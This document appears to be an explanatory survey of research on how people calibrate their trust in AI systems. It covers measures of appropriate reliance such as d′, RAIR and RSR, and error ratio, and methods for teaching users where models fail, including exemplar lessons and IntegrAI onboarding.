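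Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from exam research in which a score depends on the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. Here, "ability" meant what participants thought their partner's ability was. A model with a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than a model with just one, so they noticed some strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than a person's, and still did after seeing scores that showed otherwise.

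The participants paired with a weak AI show how generalising can mislead people. After the first round, they lowered their expectations on all four topics, even though they had been underestimating the AI on maths and video games. Their estimates still hadn't reached its true scores by the last round, though by then they had seen only three scores per topic. The study ran in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and people's expectations may have changed since.

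Distrust can also spread between topics. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Confidence was normally a useful guide, but after ten questions one group saw five wrong answers in a row with confidence of 70% or more. The scores then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly. A group that saw no misleading scores bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% correctly. Seeing five right answers with low confidence had a smaller negative effect.

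When the AI's confidently wrong answers were all about maths or all about trivia, bets on that type of question fell by 0.94 cents. Bets on the other type also fell, by 0.53 cents, although the AI's confidence on those questions was as informative as before. Participants who saw nine confidently wrong answers got better at judging the AI again, improving from 72% correct up to the fortieth question to 84% after it, but their bets hardly rose. Some lasting caution was reasonable, because they couldn't know whether the fault would return.

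These results seem to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, which found that one answer usually has no effect on what people expect of another. The amount of evidence may explain the difference. Survey participants saw a single answer, often about an unrelated subject, while Kelly and colleagues showed their participants scores for whole sets of questions. In the betting game, a single confidently wrong answer also had no statistically significant effect on bets.

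Studies also disagree about how much people rely on their views of themselves when judging an AI. Kelly and colleagues found that participants' views of their own ability affected their judgements of an AI less than their judgements of another person. A study by He and colleagues found that people projected their own choices onto an AI about as much as onto other people. The different tasks may explain this. Kelly and colleagues used trivia questions, and many participants saw how their partner had scored. He and colleagues used choices between a safe and a risky payment, which, unlike trivia questions, have no right answer, so people may have had little besides their own preference to start from.

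### Which signs of failure people notice

Users can also learn from features of the output if they notice them. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 participants 16 short passages of spoken French with an English translation by Whisper, a speech translation system. For each sentence, participants could accept the translation or give up points for a professional one. A separate AI system then used the final text to answer a question about the passage. Participants earned 9 points for a correct answer with one of four sentences replaced and 6 with two replaced, and they lost 6 for missing a sentence with a critical error. Participants therefore scored best when they could tell which errors mattered.

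Participants who knew French fairly well or fluently improved with practice, but those with only basic French didn't, and tended to protect themselves by replacing more sentences. Participants learned most readily from incomplete or unnatural translations and from noisy or ambiguous speech. They watched for rare words and names from the start.

The topic of the passage was the hardest clue for participants to use. Whisper did worse on sports than on science, and the researchers had chosen mostly sports passages for the cases with serious errors. Participants knew that the passages covered only these two topics, yet they lost more points on topic-related errors than on any other kind. Checking passages about sports would have been a simple failure heuristic that they could apply before reading the translation. They learned mainly from how the speech and the translation sounded, which helps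 less when a wrong translation is fluent.

Some participants also saw a transcript of what the system had heard, and others saw highlights on likely errors.

| | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

People who saw highlights often replaced every highlighted sentence, so they got more correct answers but lost points. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts are better for building a mental model. The evidence is weak, since each condition had only 15 people. Transcripts seemed to help people with intermediate French a great deal, but fluent speakers scored lower with them than without, perhaps because they listened less carefully.

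### Do errors on easy tasks put people off more?

If people assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do, a tool that fails on easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often on hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five. They then saw a summary that included its error rate.

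Next, participants wrote their own instructions for a series of diagrams. For each diagram, they bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and they bought the chance at that price only if their bid was at least as high, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth. For example, someone who was indifferent to risk and thought the tool had a 50% chance of success should have bid about 25 cents.

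Seeing more errors led people to bid less, with bids averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents). Seeing several errors did not make the type of error matter more.

Anthis and colleagues explain this with their distinction between alignment and clarity. Errors on simple diagrams were less aligned with participants' expectations than errors on complex ones. But both patterns depended on the diagram's complexity, so they were about equally easy to spot and could be equally clear to participants. The researchers expect obscure errors, such as failures on labels with unusual characters, to reduce use more than strange but obvious ones.

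The experiment may also have missed a real effect of whether the errors were easy or hard. At the success rates participants had just seen, the value of a chance to use the tool fell from 45 cents after one error to 25 after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents, perhaps because people doubted their own ability to write good instructions. Since bids responded so weakly to the number of errors, they may not have shown a smaller effect of error type. The margin of error allows a difference of about 3 cents between easy and hard errors, which is as much as bids fell between one error and three.

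Average bids can also hide what people learned. A participant who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged.

Errors on easy diagrams did, however, reduce participants' stated expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors also bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. The bidding result came from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the idea that people with little other knowledge of AI judge it more by how hard a task is for humans.

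*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings of an AI that detects people for driverless trains. Missing a barely visible person lowered the AI's rating by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more than that.

How hard tasks are for humans may therefore affect what people say about a system more than what they will pay to use it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the parents in the study by Dreyfuss and Raux also changed their behaviour after seeing unreasonable mistakes. Being shown the error rate may matter too, because people who know that a tool failed three times out of ten have less need to infer its ability from which tasks it failed. The parents had seen a few failures but no error rate, which is closer to the situation of most people trying a new chatbot.

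## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests that what people say about a system can differ from how they use it. A researcher who knows only one can't tell whether people recognize when the system is right.

### Trust that fits the case

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs on the kind of case at hand, so calibrated trust may be high or low. If a chatbot translates well from Arabic into English but badly from English into Arabic, a translator who trusts it only for translation into English is better calibrated than a colleague who trusts it for both.

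*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes three properties of trust that Lee and See distinguished in research on automation. Calibration is whether trust matches the system's real capabilities, resolution is how much trust changes when those capabilities change, and specificity is how finely trust varies with the situation. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally for every task has trust with low specificity, even if that level of trust is right on average.

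*CRiDiT* (2026) presents a testbed for monitoring trust while people use an AI system. It measures calibration by subtracting an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. A gap close to zero counts as good calibration, a large positive gap as over-trust and a large negative gap as under-trust. But if both estimates are averages over many tasks, a user can have a gap of zero and still trust the wrong answers.

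Any such comparison also needs a standard of correctness. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that trust calibration makes sense only when there is a known right answer, a stable standard and a settled set of goals and options. They imagine a hiker whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. The tool was right about the distance, but distance may not have mattered most. Calibration is therefore easier to measure for a translation or a diagnosis than for a decision about which goal to pursue.

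### What people say and what they do

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, for instance by asking people how much they agree with "I think I can trust the AI". They can observe reliance directly by recording whether people follow the system's advice.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Questionnaires can also miss a change in behaviour. When Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) added explanations to an AI's advice in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, people who had first answered wrongly switched to the right advice more often, but the average trust rating hardly changed (4.45 out of 7 without explanations, 4.40 with them). People also may not distinguish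 between the things a questionnaire asks about. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) found that lay users could barely separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its accuracy.

### Three users of the same system

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts 80 of the answers at random. User B uses a failure heuristic to pick out 20 answers to reject, and accepts the other 80. User C has become wary of the system in general after seeing it fail, so they accept only 40 answers, also at random.

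| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 72 | 32 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Response bias, c | −0.84 | −0.51 | 0.25 |

A and B accept answers equally often, so their average trust looks the same, but only B can tell right answers from wrong ones. C is more cautious than B but accepts just as many wrong answers and rejects 40 more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers C accepts are right.

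The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. Let H be the share of right advice a person follows and F the share of wrong advice. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means a tendency to accept advice, and a positive c a tendency to reject it.

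Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and the truth of headlines. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. The second figure is high partly because they rejected most advice, right or wrong. The two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. On the whole, people were closer to C than to B.

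Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the same two problems by the loss each causes. They compare a person's results with those of an ideal judge who makes the best use of available information. Reliance loss is what the ideal judge would lose by having to accept the same share of advice as the person. Discrimination loss is what the person loses beyond that by accepting advice on the wrong cases.

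To see the difference, suppose that A, B and C answer the rejected questions themselves and get half of them right, and that B's heuristic is the best information available. B ends up with 82 right answers and A with 74. Since they accept the same number, all eight of A's lost answers are discrimination loss. C ends up with 62. Someone who used B's heuristic but accepted only 40 answers would get 66, so C loses 16 by accepting too few answers and 4 by choosing them badly. (Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, which this example ignores.)

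The example also shows why they reject the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A does worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 80, and this suggests underreliance. Yet 16 of A's 26 mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, which suggests overreliance. The underlying problem is that A chooses which answers to accept at random, and telling A to accept more or fewer would not fix that.

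Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did accept too much advice, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The main analysis probably overstates what an ideal judge could achieve, because it lets the judge learn from every chance pattern in the data, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

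### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

If a user and an AI system give the same answer, an observer can't tell whether the user relied on the system. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show the AI's advice and let them revise. They calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the advice was right

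Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the advice was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Someone who accepts all advice has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who rejects all advice has an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Because RAIR doesn't measure gullibility and RSR doesn't measure stubbornness, researchers have to read them together. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), for example, people who took longer to decide kept more of their correct answers but also rejected more correct advice.

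An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that a single ratio can easily mislead. About 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

| | RAIR | RSR | Wrong advice followed (1 − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

Without explanations, people in Schemmer and colleagues' study mostly stuck to their first answer. They followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The RSR of 72% is therefore weak evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues read it that way. With explanations, the difference grew to about eight percentage points, which is better evidence of discrimination than either RSR figure, although the rise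 in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

The ratios also leave out how often each situation arises. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice participants saw was wrong. People without explanations got 54% of the reviews right after seeing it. A formula from Berger and colleagues gives the accuracy to expect with the AI's normal error rate. If p is the person's accuracy alone and q the AI's, it is

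pq + p(1 − q) × RSR + (1 − p)q × RAIR.

These participants' reluctance to take the AI's advice did little harm in the experiment. In normal use, with the same RAIR and RSR, they would have got about 65% right, far below the 86% they could have got by accepting all of its advice.

Both ratios also ignore every case where the user's first answer and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that this excludes four of the eight possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer. In one of the four, the user first makes the same mistake as the AI, then reconsiders and corrects it, which may be what a good failure heuristic would prompt. With more than two options, the ratios can also miss disagreements. For example, participants in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If the user says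 influenza and the AI says a cold, but the patient has dengue, the case counts towards neither ratio.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts the ratios to LLMs and adds a third measure, the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. A person who follows 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice scores 2.25, and one who follows both equally often scores 1. A very cautious person can score well while rejecting most of the correct advice. For example, someone who follows 4% of correct advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 4.

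### Team accuracy and error prediction

Team accuracy is the share of cases a person gets right with the system's help, and error prediction is how well the person predicts whether the system will get a case right. Learning a rule of thumb for when the system fails can improve error prediction without improving team accuracy.

Someone who knows B's heuristic may still be unable to answer any of the questions alone. The heuristic picks out 20 answers, of which 12 are wrong. If this person accepts all the AI's answers, team accuracy is 80%, the same as without the heuristic. If they leave those 20 questions blank, it falls to 72%. A researcher who measured only team accuracy would conclude that the heuristic was useless or harmful, even though the person now knows which answers to take to an expert. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues,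 2025) proposes measuring error prediction for this reason.

An overall score for error prediction can also be misleading. A person using the heuristic correctly predicts 72 of the AI's right answers and 12 of its wrong ones, for a score of 84. Someone who always expects the AI to be right scores 80 without knowing anything about its failures. The difference is clearer if researchers score the AI's successes and failures separately and average the two. The person using the heuristic then averages 75% (90% on successes and 60% on failures), while the person who always expects success averages 50% (100% and 0%).

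Team accuracy can also rise without users getting any better at predicting the system's errors. Users who accept more advice from a very accurate system will usually get more answers right, and an explanation may teach them something about the task itself.

### From a failure heuristic to a better decision

Even a true heuristic about when an AI system fails leads to better decisions only if the user recalls it at the right moment, correctly recognises which cases it covers, has a better option than accepting the answer, and takes that option.

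People may fail to recall a heuristic because they learn it at one time and need it at another, often when they are busy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies this point to tests of AI knowledge: someone who knows that models invent things may still miss an invention in their own work under time pressure.

A user who remembers the heuristic may still apply it to the wrong cases. "Check anything that varies between the nations of the UK" is easy to remember but helps only users who know which rules vary. Users can also apply a heuristic too widely. Stringham and colleagues found signs that people had matched questions to descriptions of failures that did not clearly apply.

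Of the 20 answers that B rejects, eight (40%) were right, so B gains by answering those questions without the AI only if B would get more than 40% of them right. This can be hard when the AI is much better at the task. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Guo and colleagues calculated that even an ideal judge would gain only slightly from combining the human and AI judgments instead of always following the AI.

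The alternative can also be another person. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and an AI answered independently and a second person settled any disagreement. In all ten datasets, decisions would have been more accurate than when people were shown the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But this would have required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and someone using a chatbot alone at home may have nobody to ask.

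Finally, users may know what to do and still not do it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites research suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so they take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet. But in *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake tended to reject wrong advice less often.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose a user recalls B's heuristic 80% of the time, recognises 80% of the cases it covers, acts on it 80% of the time and answers 80% of the rejected questions correctly. If these chances are independent and the user accepts all of the AI's other answers, team accuracy rises from 80% to about 84%. It would reach 88% if the user always recalled the heuristic, recognised the cases it covers and acted on it. A small experiment could easily miss a four-point gain, even with a true heuristic that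 the user followed fairly well.

### What a study must measure

To show that calibration has improved, researchers have to record responses to right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a training course turned A into C. The number of wrong answers accepted would fall from 16 to 8, but the number of right answers accepted would also halve, from 64 to 32. Researchers who reported only overreliance would call the course a success. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a similar result. After an exercise in finding an AI's faults, participants relied on the system less, but not more appropriately.

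A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, people can raise the score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

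If people's acceptance of wrong answers falls more than their acceptance of right ones, that doesn't prove they have become better at telling the two apart. Suppose that people first accept 98% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, and after a warning accept 84% and 50%. Acceptance has fallen by 14 points for right answers and 34 for wrong ones. Yet d′ is about 1 both times, which is what signal detection theory predicts if people become more cautious but no better at telling which answers are wrong. Their decisions may still improve if they were too trusting before.

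Researchers also need to know how well people do without the AI, either from their first answers or from a comparison group. Otherwise they can't tell a useless heuristic from a useful one held by someone who had no better alternative to the AI. Asking people to predict whether the AI will succeed on new cases, including some the heuristic doesn't cover, would show whether they remember the heuristic and apply it correctly. Comparing those predictions with what people then do would show whether they act on the heuristic.

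All of these measurements require enough wrong answers. An AI that is 80% accurate makes only four mistakes in 20 questions, too few to show much about how well one person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by making half the advice wrong, so each participant saw eight mistakes in 16 reviews. At the AI's real error rate, each participant would have had to judge about 57 reviews to see that many.

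## Teaching users where a system fails

Developers who want to teach users where a system fails have to find rules of thumb worth remembering, explain them in words users understand, and get users to apply them to the right cases. Experiments have had problems with each of these steps.

### Coverage and error ratio

A failure heuristic is most useful if it describes many of the system's errors and few of its right answers. Stringham and colleagues measure these two qualities separately, using a set of test cases that the system has already attempted. Let W be the cases it got wrong, R the cases it got right, and G the cases that the heuristic describes. Then

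coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W| and error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ R|.

Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that the heuristic describes. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers among the cases the heuristic describes.

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong. One heuristic describes 60 of the tasks, and the system gets 30 of those wrong. The heuristic's coverage is 30/100 = 0.30, and its error ratio is 30/30 = 1.0, compared with 100/900 = 0.11 for the system as a whole. A user who checks those 60 tasks will find 30 errors, whereas checking 60 tasks at random would find about six.

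Broadening a heuristic tends to raise its coverage and lower its error ratio, as two more heuristics for the same system illustrate.

| Heuristic | Tasks described | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 500 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Narrow | 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

With the broad heuristic, the user would check half of all tasks. The narrow one is nearly always right but misses 95 errors, so users would need many such rules to catch most errors.

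The error ratio, r, also determines how accurate the user's alternative must be, because the system is right on 1/(1 + r) of the cases the heuristic describes. Users who answer those cases without the system do better only if they are right more than 50% of the time at a ratio of 1.0, or more than 67% at 0.5. A lower ratio may still justify a warning if mistakes are serious. Stringham and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, might deserve attention.

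The researchers applied the measures to two collections of test questions. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with the skill it requires. They counted a subject or skill as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|
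| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

The models did have teachable failure patterns. The five groups in the first row were all the maths subjects in the set, though, so the lesson is only "check all maths". The last row suggests that such lessons help less with better models, since a user who learned GPT-4o's one weak skill perfectly would still have no warning of 89% of its errors. Both models are now old, and developers may have to accept lower error ratios to find any pattern in more accurate ones.

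### Descriptions shown beside the answer

The simplest way to pass on a heuristic is to display it when it applies. Cabrera and colleagues call these messages behaviour descriptions and say they should be actionable, so that users know whether and how to override the system. They should be simple, because too much detail makes people worse at noticing errors. They should also be significant, covering only failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

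To test the idea, the researchers recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and the descriptions. Every participant labelled 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one set where it was weak and one of five in another.

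| Task | AI 40% accurate | AI 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Is a hotel review genuine or fake? | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| What does a satellite image show? | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Which species is this bird? | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Participants in the third group saw the description only with items from the weak groups, so they didn't have to remember it or work out whether it applied. Another favourable condition was that the weak groups contained seven of the AI's eight errors, which gives a coverage of 0.88 and an error ratio of 2.3. The researchers had also told all participants who had an AI that it was 90% accurate, when it was right on 73% of the items they saw. This may have made the descriptions look more useful, since nothing else corrected that figure.

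On reviews and birds, participants with descriptions were more accurate than those working alone, by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points on reviews and by up to 16 points on birds. They were not significantly more accurate overall than participants who saw only the AI's answers in either task. On satellite images, the three groups did not differ significantly, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help.

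Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways the descriptions helped. One was that people corrected the AI's mistakes. This was clear only for the woodpeckers, where participants who saw just the AI's answers did worse than both other groups, so the descriptions undid harm the AI had caused.

The other effect was that people followed the AI more on the 20 ordinary items, where it was 95% accurate. This is sensible, because someone who knows where most of the errors are has less reason to doubt the other answers. The researchers found this effect the more consistent of the two, but they report no significant difference on these items between participants who had descriptions and those who had only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

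In the review task, the descriptions clearly stated the AI's accuracy but left participants to work out how to act on it. There were only two possible labels, so a participant who knew that the AI was 20% accurate on reviews with many exclamation marks could have always picked the opposite label and been right on four out of five of them. People working alone got only 56% of the reviews right. Yet the descriptions brought no significant gain on either group of reviews where the AI was weak.

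The descriptions made no significant difference to participants' ratings of how helpful the AI was, how likely they were to use it again or how much they trusted it. A developer who had run only a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the descriptions did nothing.

Some participants found a pattern without help. One who had seen only the AI's answers wrote that it usually got the main class of bird right but could get the subclass wrong. That rule explains why the AI did poorly on both groups of birds, and it is more general than the description of either group.

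### Learning rules from chosen examples

A developer can show a warning beside a risky case only if the software can recognise such cases. Onboarding instead teaches users rules about where the system fails before they start, and users must then remember the rules and recognise the cases themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), users worked out the rules from examples.

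Each lesson began with a question about a passage from Wikipedia. The user answered it or clicked a button to let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The user then saw two related examples, one where relying on the AI was right and one where it was not, with the most important words highlighted. Finally, the user wrote down a rule, for example that the AI is bad at questions about music.

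An algorithm chose the examples. It assumes that people facing a new case remember similar ones from their training and do what was right there, or follow their old habits if they remember none. It picks the example that would prevent the most mistakes by such a person, then the one that would prevent the most of the remaining mistakes, and so on. If the assumptions hold, this achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement from the best set of examples.

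The algorithm works much better if it is given information about the user's weaknesses. In one simulation, untaught users fell 16.7 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy. Thirty examples cut the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had information about which questions the user tended to get wrong, but only to 13.5 points when it didn't.

The experiment with real people used a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so a perfect rule existed for every topic. Fifty participants went through nine lessons and then answered 15 questions, eight of which the AI got wrong. They couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, but the rules they had written stayed on the screen. Another 50 participants had no lessons but could see the AI's answers.

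Of the 50 taught participants, 25 wrote accurate rules, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote irrelevant rules. In a third group, whose lessons had highlighted words but no contrasting examples, only 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules, which suggests that the contrasting examples helped. The scores below measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

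| | All questions | Questions left to the AI | Questions answered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, accurate rules | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Taught, inaccurate rules | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| Not taught, saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Overall, taught participants scored 58.2, about the same as the untaught group. That is a respectable result, since the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The nine-point difference between people with accurate and inaccurate rules is harder to interpret, because those who wrote accurate rules may have been more careful people or better readers who would have scored higher anyway.

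The middle column is the most surprising. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who left questions to it at random would have scored 46.7, and someone who followed perfect rules would have scored 100. Participants with accurate rules scored 53.4, so almost half of the questions they left to the AI were on topics where it always failed. The rules were in front of them, so they can't have forgotten them, but they may have misjudged which topic a question belonged to or ignored what they had written. MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* reports that the researchers were puzzled about why people did not follow their own mental models.

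### How IntegrAI finds and words its rules

Half of the participants had failed to write accurate rules, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built an algorithm called IntegrAI to write them. In one task, people had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. The method has five steps.

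1. **Recording current behaviour.** For the traffic-light task, 25 people judged images alone and then with the AI, without any training. The researchers could then see for each image whether the person or the AI did better, and whether people had relied on the AI.

2. **Embedding.** A model turns each case into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar cases lie close together. For images, the researchers used CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space. Pictures that lie close together are therefore likely to share a description in words.

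3. **Region search.** The algorithm looks for groups of neighbouring cases in which people should change what they do. Each region has a centre, a radius and a recommendation, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The search also adjusts how much each dimension of the space counts. It tries to maximise

   gain = Σ (loss from current behaviour − loss from following the recommendation),

   where the sum runs over all cases in the region. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases must call for the same action. The algorithm adds the best region it finds and repeats the search, counting only the gains still available.

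4. **Description.** An LLM reads captions for 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them. The algorithm then looks for two counterexamples: the case outside the region that best fits the description, and the case inside that fits it worst. The LLM sees both and tries again.

5. **Onboarding.** The user attempts a case from the region and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the recommendation, a gallery of similar cases and figures for how well people and the AI do on them. At the end, the user repeats any lessons they got wrong.

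The paper illustrates the fourth step with a region of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and various kinds of weather but left out the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. One counterexample was a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description specified a "clear and uncongested highway during the night". In a separate test on pictures of apples, the LLM wrote "fruit" when it saw only examples from inside the region and "apple" when it also saw examples from outside.

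Unlike coverage and error ratio, the gain in the third step depends on the user as well as the AI. Teaching people about a group of cases where the AI often fails gains nothing if they already ignore the AI on those cases. A group can also be worth teaching because people trust the AI too little there.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

The researchers tested onboarding on the traffic light task and on MMLU exam questions, which participants answered with help from GPT-3.5. Each condition had 50 participants. Some participants saw IntegrAI's recommendations and descriptions beside each relevant case, either after onboarding or without it.

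| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (5.2 in the paper's summary). With onboarding, the person and the AI together also did better than either alone. Onboarding had no effect on the exam questions.

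It is less certain that IntegrAI's rules caused the improvement. Another group, given simpler onboarding without descriptions and with regions from a different algorithm, reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than no onboarding, but given the margins of error, it was not clearly worse than 82.6%. Practice with feedback may account for some of the gain.

The evidence that recommendations without onboarding do harm is weak. On the exam questions, accuracy fell by about five points and people took six seconds longer per question, but the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.101). On traffic lights, the same kind of recommendations went with slightly higher accuracy. In MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, Mozannar says that people given only recommendations seem to "get confused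 and don't know what to do", and dislike being told what to do.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why onboarding did not help with the exam questions. GPT-3.5 gave a short explanation with each answer, and these explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, so participants already had a useful warning. GPT-3.5 was also about 20 points more accurate than the participants.

The second reason is easy to quantify with the error ratio. People who were right 52.8% of the time would gain by answering alone only where GPT-3.5's error ratio was above about 0.9, or nearly one wrong answer for every right one. For the traffic lights, where people were right 78.5% of the time, a ratio above about 0.27 would have been enough. Far more failure heuristics can clear the lower bar. (The calculation assumes that people do as well on the cases in question as they do on average.)

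Everyone, including the comparison group, had also read a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on certain kinds of case, so the experiment measured what the lessons added to a short written briefing. Some of the card's information was hard to use. For the traffic-light task, it listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 90% on images with more than five, but a participant who could count the traffic lights would not have needed the AI.

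### Why the exam lessons seemed to fail

Stringham and colleagues considered three possible reasons the method failed: the model had no failure patterns worth teaching, the algorithm described them badly, or the researchers measured the wrong result. GPT-3.5's high error ratios on several subjects ruled out the first.

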